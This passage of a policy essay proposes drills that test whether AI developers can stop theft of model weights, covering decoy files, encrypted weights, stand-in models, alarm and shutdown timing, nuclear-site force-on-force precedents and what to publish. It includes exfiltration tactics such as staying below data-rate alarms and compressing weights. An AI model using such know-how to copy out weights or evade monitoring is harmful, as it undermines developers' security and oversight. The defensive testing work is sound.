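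Because a thief can compress real weights, the test needs two thresholds for success. For the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, the testers would have to extract 2 terabytes to represent an uncompressed theft, or 288 gigabytes to represent one compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. The lower threshold assumes compression that the testers haven't done. Defenders might notice the computing power this compression would use, so the testers could first run a job on the cluster that uses the same amount.

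The control team should run the server that receives the data. It can rent one from a hosting company that the defenders don't associate with the developer, so that monitoring software doesn't classify the traffic as internal. Running the server gives the team its own count of what arrived and lets it end the transfer at any moment.

The worst mistake the testers could make is to copy the real weights. This could happen if a tester picked the wrong folder, since an account that can read the random file can probably read the real weights too. To limit the damage, software on the receiving server can compare each block with the expected one, delete it, and close the connection at the first mismatch. With one-megabyte blocks, the mistake would expose a few megabytes of the model at most.

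Storing the stand-in file costs little, so most of the expense is several weeks of skilled people's time. The main difference from a real theft is that no server ever loads the file and nobody can rebuild a working model from it.

### Encrypted weights without the key

In another design, the testers take the real weights in encrypted form, while the key stays in a device they aren't allowed to attack. The file's name, history and alarms are genuine, so the testers can't recognise it as a decoy.

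Someone who kept an encrypted copy of the weights and obtained the key years later would have the model, so the receiving server should again delete each block as it arrives. The developer could also encrypt a separate copy with a key made for the test, then destroy that key afterwards. This is safer, but the new file would lack the original's history of daily use, which was a major reason for choosing real weights.

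The test also leaves out stealing the decryption key. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo explained how confidential computing would protect it. The key stays inside a protected environment, often a separate chip, that runs only approved code. This code decrypts the weights, uses them to answer a question, and never releases them. A control team could protect a small dummy file in the same way and ask the testers to get a readable copy.

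Nevo warned that this protection isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks and needs extra measures against side channels such as power use. Thiergart and colleagues add that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out. The testers should try such combinations, because checking each operation separately would miss them.

Encrypted files can't be compressed, so moving them takes about seven times as long as moving a compressed copy of the readable weights. If defenders stop the testers after a fifth of the encrypted file has left, a thief with the key might already have taken all the weights in compressed form.

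### A model the developer can afford to lose

A public model with some extra training can stand in for the developer's best model. For a full test, the developer uses the same approvals and key system for the stand-in as for its best model, runs it on the same servers, and has staff use it so that machines load it every day. The testers can take it from storage or from a server's memory, compress it, send it out and rebuild it. The control team then tests the rebuilt model and compares its score with the original stand-in's.

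This design tests every stage of a theft, including whether the stolen copy works. It is also the most expensive, because the developer has to set aside chips to run a model it doesn't need.

Public models may also be too small. GPT-OSS-120B takes up 120 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so the testers would have to send it about 17 times to move two terabytes. They would need to encrypt each copy differently, because equipment that removes duplicate data might otherwise send the model only once.

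One of the developer's own retired models might be closer in size to the real target, but it is riskier. If it leaked, it could reveal how the developer builds its models, and it may still be dangerous.

### A flag test joined to a transfer test

The developer can also divide the work between two teams. A break-in team starts outside the network and tries to read a flag in the weight storage. If it succeeds, it stops, and the control team records which account the break-in team used, what that account can do and which alarms went off. A transfer team then takes over the account and tries to send out the random file. If the handover takes only a few hours, the defenders are still as alert, or as unaware, as they were when the break-in ended.

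This solves a problem in the earlier worked example, where the developer tested break-ins and transfers separately and couldn't tell how one affected the other. Suppose the break-in team captures the flag in four of ten exercises, and the transfer team gets the data out unseen after one of those four. The best estimate is then one theft in ten attempts, and it doesn't assume that the two stages are independent. With only ten exercises, the 95 percent confidence interval is again 0.3 to 45 percent.

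If the defenders catch the testers late in the exercise, the control team can let the transfer continue, but it no longer counts as undetected. *Types of purple teaming* describes this method, which is used in bank testing and called catch-and-release.

The handover is artificial, because a thief who had spent months in the network would know it better than a transfer team that had just arrived. Still, joined tests with random data are probably the best place for a developer to start, since they are fairly cheap and no part of the model has to leave the network.

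### What to measure

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance on testing the security of nuclear sites. IAEA's *Preparation, Conduct and Evaluation of Exercises to Test Security Contingency Plans* advises evaluators to concentrate on results and timing, because people can follow every procedure and still fail. For a transfer of weights, the control team should record:

- how much data left before the first alarm;
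- the time from the first byte to the first alarm;
- the time from the first byte to the shutdown, when no more data can leave by that route;
- whether the defenders identified what the testers were taking, and through which account.

The alarm and the shutdown need to be timed separately because staff may see an alarm and do nothing, as OpenAI's did in June 2026 when they traced suspicious activity to a test. The amount lost is the average transfer rate times the time to shutdown. At 50 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy out a compressed version of the example model in under six days, so an alarm on the first day wouldn't prevent the theft if nobody acted on it for a week.

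Identification matters because defenders who mistake a theft for a faulty backup may block one address and leave the thief's account working. The control team should also count the other alarms the defenders received during the drill, because one real alarm is much easier to pick out among five than among five hundred.

### How nuclear sites rehearse a theft

Sites that hold material for nuclear weapons also have to test their defences against theft without letting any of it leave the site. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees commercial sites. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, power plants must defend against sabotage, and two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also defend against the theft of material such as highly enriched uranium.

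Each site has a "force-on-force" inspection every three years. Inspectors walk through the site, rehearse attacks on a model of it, and plan the exercises with help from serving members of the US special operations forces. Mock attackers then carry out the plans at the site with simulated weapons and explosives. A separate group of guards fights them while the normal guard force continues to protect the site.

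Testers can also simulate the material that attackers try to steal. In a 2008 drill at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mock terrorists reached a payload of simulated fissile material, The Washington Times (2008) reported. The payload was in a building that also held about 2,000 pounds of real plutonium and weapons-grade uranium. The equivalent for model weights is a random file stored beside the real ones.

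In guidance to its inspectors, the U.S. Department of Energy (1999) also preferred real sites, because mock facilities don't normally show well enough how guards would perform in their usual surroundings. It let mock attackers have information that real ones could gather over a long time, and told inspectors not to draw a win-or-lose conclusion from any single test.

Official reviews have found that these exercises are easy to distort. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2003 that plants used more guards during NRC exercises than on a normal day. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics and carried rubber guns. In 2006 GAO found that the exercises had improved, but that a leak about one planned attack might have helped the guards.

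*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, describes a June 2003 test at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious. Investigators called the results "tainted" after finding that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before.

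Guards also told the investigators about cheating that went back to the 1980s, such as removing the batteries from the laser equipment that registered hits. The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them. Guards had accused two employees of passing on secret plans, but both denied it. The company that employed the guards had helped plan the tests. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) examined another leak at Y-12 in 2012.

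An AI developer should write down the expected result before a drill, because the surprising score at Y-12 exposed the leak. It should also keep the defenders' managers out of the planning. Finally, it needs an equivalent of the uninvolved guard force, such as two people who know about the drill and, during the drill, watch every attempt to read the real weights.

The comparison has limits. Guards wearing laser equipment know they are in an exercise, whereas an AI developer can keep a drill secret from its defenders. A stock check can also detect stolen uranium, but copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft that nobody notices during the transfer may never be discovered.

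### One drill from plan to result

In this invented example, a developer has a two-terabyte model and an alarm that goes off when any account sends out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. The developer starts planning in April for a drill in October, since the IAEA suggests about six months' preparation for a live exercise. The control team places the random file, rents the receiving server, and writes down its prediction that the defenders will stop the transfer within three days.

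In October, an outside break-in team tricks an engineer into giving up a password, gains control of the job scheduler's account and reads the flag without setting off an alarm. The transfer team takes over the next morning and sends 20 gigabytes a day.

| Day | What happens | Total data out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The transfer begins | 0 |
| 6 | Monitoring software reports that the scheduler is contacting an unfamiliar address | 120 gigabytes |
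| 9 | An analyst reads the alert and suspects a badly configured backup | 180 gigabytes |
| 11 | The analyst blocks the address, and the transfer stops | 220 gigabytes |
| 12 | The control team tells the defenders about the drill | 220 gigabytes |

The defenders stopped the theft after 220 gigabytes had left. The developer could truthfully announce that this was 11 percent of the file, but it was also 76 percent of a compressed copy, and the transfer team needed only another three and a half days to finish one. If the team had sent 45 gigabytes a day, still below the alarm's threshold, and the defenders had taken the same eleven days, 495 gigabytes would have left. The defenders might have noticed the faster transfer sooner, but the developer would need another drill to find out.

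The IAEA suggests grading weaknesses as minor, major or critical. Leaving the alert unread for three days might count as major. The analyst also blocked the address but left the scheduler's account able to read the weights, which is a critical weakness because a real thief could have started again that evening through another address. The control team reports this at once and sends its full report within a few weeks, as the IAEA advises. The developer then removes the account's access. It also repeats the drill, because the defenders took almost four times as long as the control team had predicted.

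### Who could run the tests

A developer's own staff could run such drills most cheaply. But Nevo argued that the developer needs an outside team if the government or the public is to rely on the results. Nevo also thought that testers' pay should depend partly on their success. In a transfer drill, the developer could pay the testers for each gigabyte they move out before the first alarm, which would give them a reason to avoid detection.

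Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government organise tests of AI developers. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into training data, computing clusters and development systems, and private security firms would separately try to corrupt models. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly worried about enemies secretly tampering with models, but a thief would have to get through many of the same defences.

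The firms would work on copies of the training systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this gives up some realism for safety, and they aren't confident that the copies would be realistic enough. They suggest giving the firms every advantage at first, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and then removing them round by round to learn how much protection is enough.

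The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, it could be compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government counts as critical infrastructure. The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The exercise exposed weak defences in military networks and critical infrastructure and led to what eventually became US Cyber Command.

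The proposal doesn't include a transfer test, but one would be easy to add because the intelligence teams would already be trying to get into the clusters. These teams could also imitate a capable state better than a commercial firm can.

### Objections and replies

The easiest objection to answer is that a test would disrupt operations. The invented drill used about 2 megabits per second. That is about 2 percent of OpenAI's text output, which Rinberg estimates at a terabyte a day. The defenders might shut down something important in response, but the control team can step in first.

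A more serious worry is that the testers learn a route to the real weights. But the route already existed, and the developer can't close it until someone finds it. Dividing the work between a break-in team and a transfer team also helps, because neither has to learn the whole route. The developer should close the route as soon as the drill is over.

These precautions work less well with an intelligence agency, which might keep a flaw for its own use instead of reporting it. The developer could record everything the testers do on its systems but might not recognise a secret tool or learn how the tool works. Some developers could therefore reasonably prefer a private firm, even a less skilled one.

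The remaining objection is that secrecy would leave customers and the public knowing almost nothing about how well any developer had done. Banerjee and Aarne want the results classified so that attackers can't use them as a guide, with anonymous lessons shared among participating companies.

The NRC gives Congress the details in a non-public document and publishes the totals. In 2025 it rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective, and listed three more as cancelled. It also has an "indeterminate" grade, which it didn't use that year, for exercises in which a serious problem made the outcome impossible to judge.

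Totals protect individual sites' results because many sites contribute to them. In a pilot with one or two AI companies, totals wouldn't hide a bad result, so a company would have to repair the weakness before anyone published the grade.

After 2028, the NRC plans to rely more on the sites by observing one exercise that each site runs itself. The leaks at Y-12 suggest that observers should check who knew the exercise plan in advance as carefully as they check the result.

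### The minimum a developer should publish

Outsiders can interpret a drill if the developer publishes about ten facts. Developers now disclose almost none of them. The second column shows how the developer in the invented drill could fill in the form.

| What to publish | Entry for the invented drill |
|---|---|
| Date and systems covered | October; one cluster and its weight storage, but no cloud partners |
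| Testers, and the attackers they imitated | An outside firm, imitating criminals |
| Target | A random file as large as the model, with the same permissions as the weights |
| Starting point and any help | Outside the network; a second team took over the captured account |
| What the defenders knew | Nothing until the drill was over |
| How much data left | More than half of a compressed copy, but not all of it |
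| Time to alarm and to shutdown | Under one week; under two weeks |
| Whether defenders identified the target | No |
| Repairs | Critical weakness fixed; second drill planned |
| All drills that year | One completed, none cancelled |

The amounts and times are deliberately given as ranges. If the developer revealed that 20 gigabytes a day had set off no alarm until the sixth day, thieves would learn how fast they could take data before being detected. The ranges still show that no complete copy left. The developer can also keep the route, the software and the alarm settings secret, as long as an outside auditor sees the exact figures and confirms the published ranges.

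The last row prevents a developer from running five drills and publishing only the best one. The auditor should also confirm the number of drills, because outsiders cannot otherwise find out about a drill that the developer never mentions.
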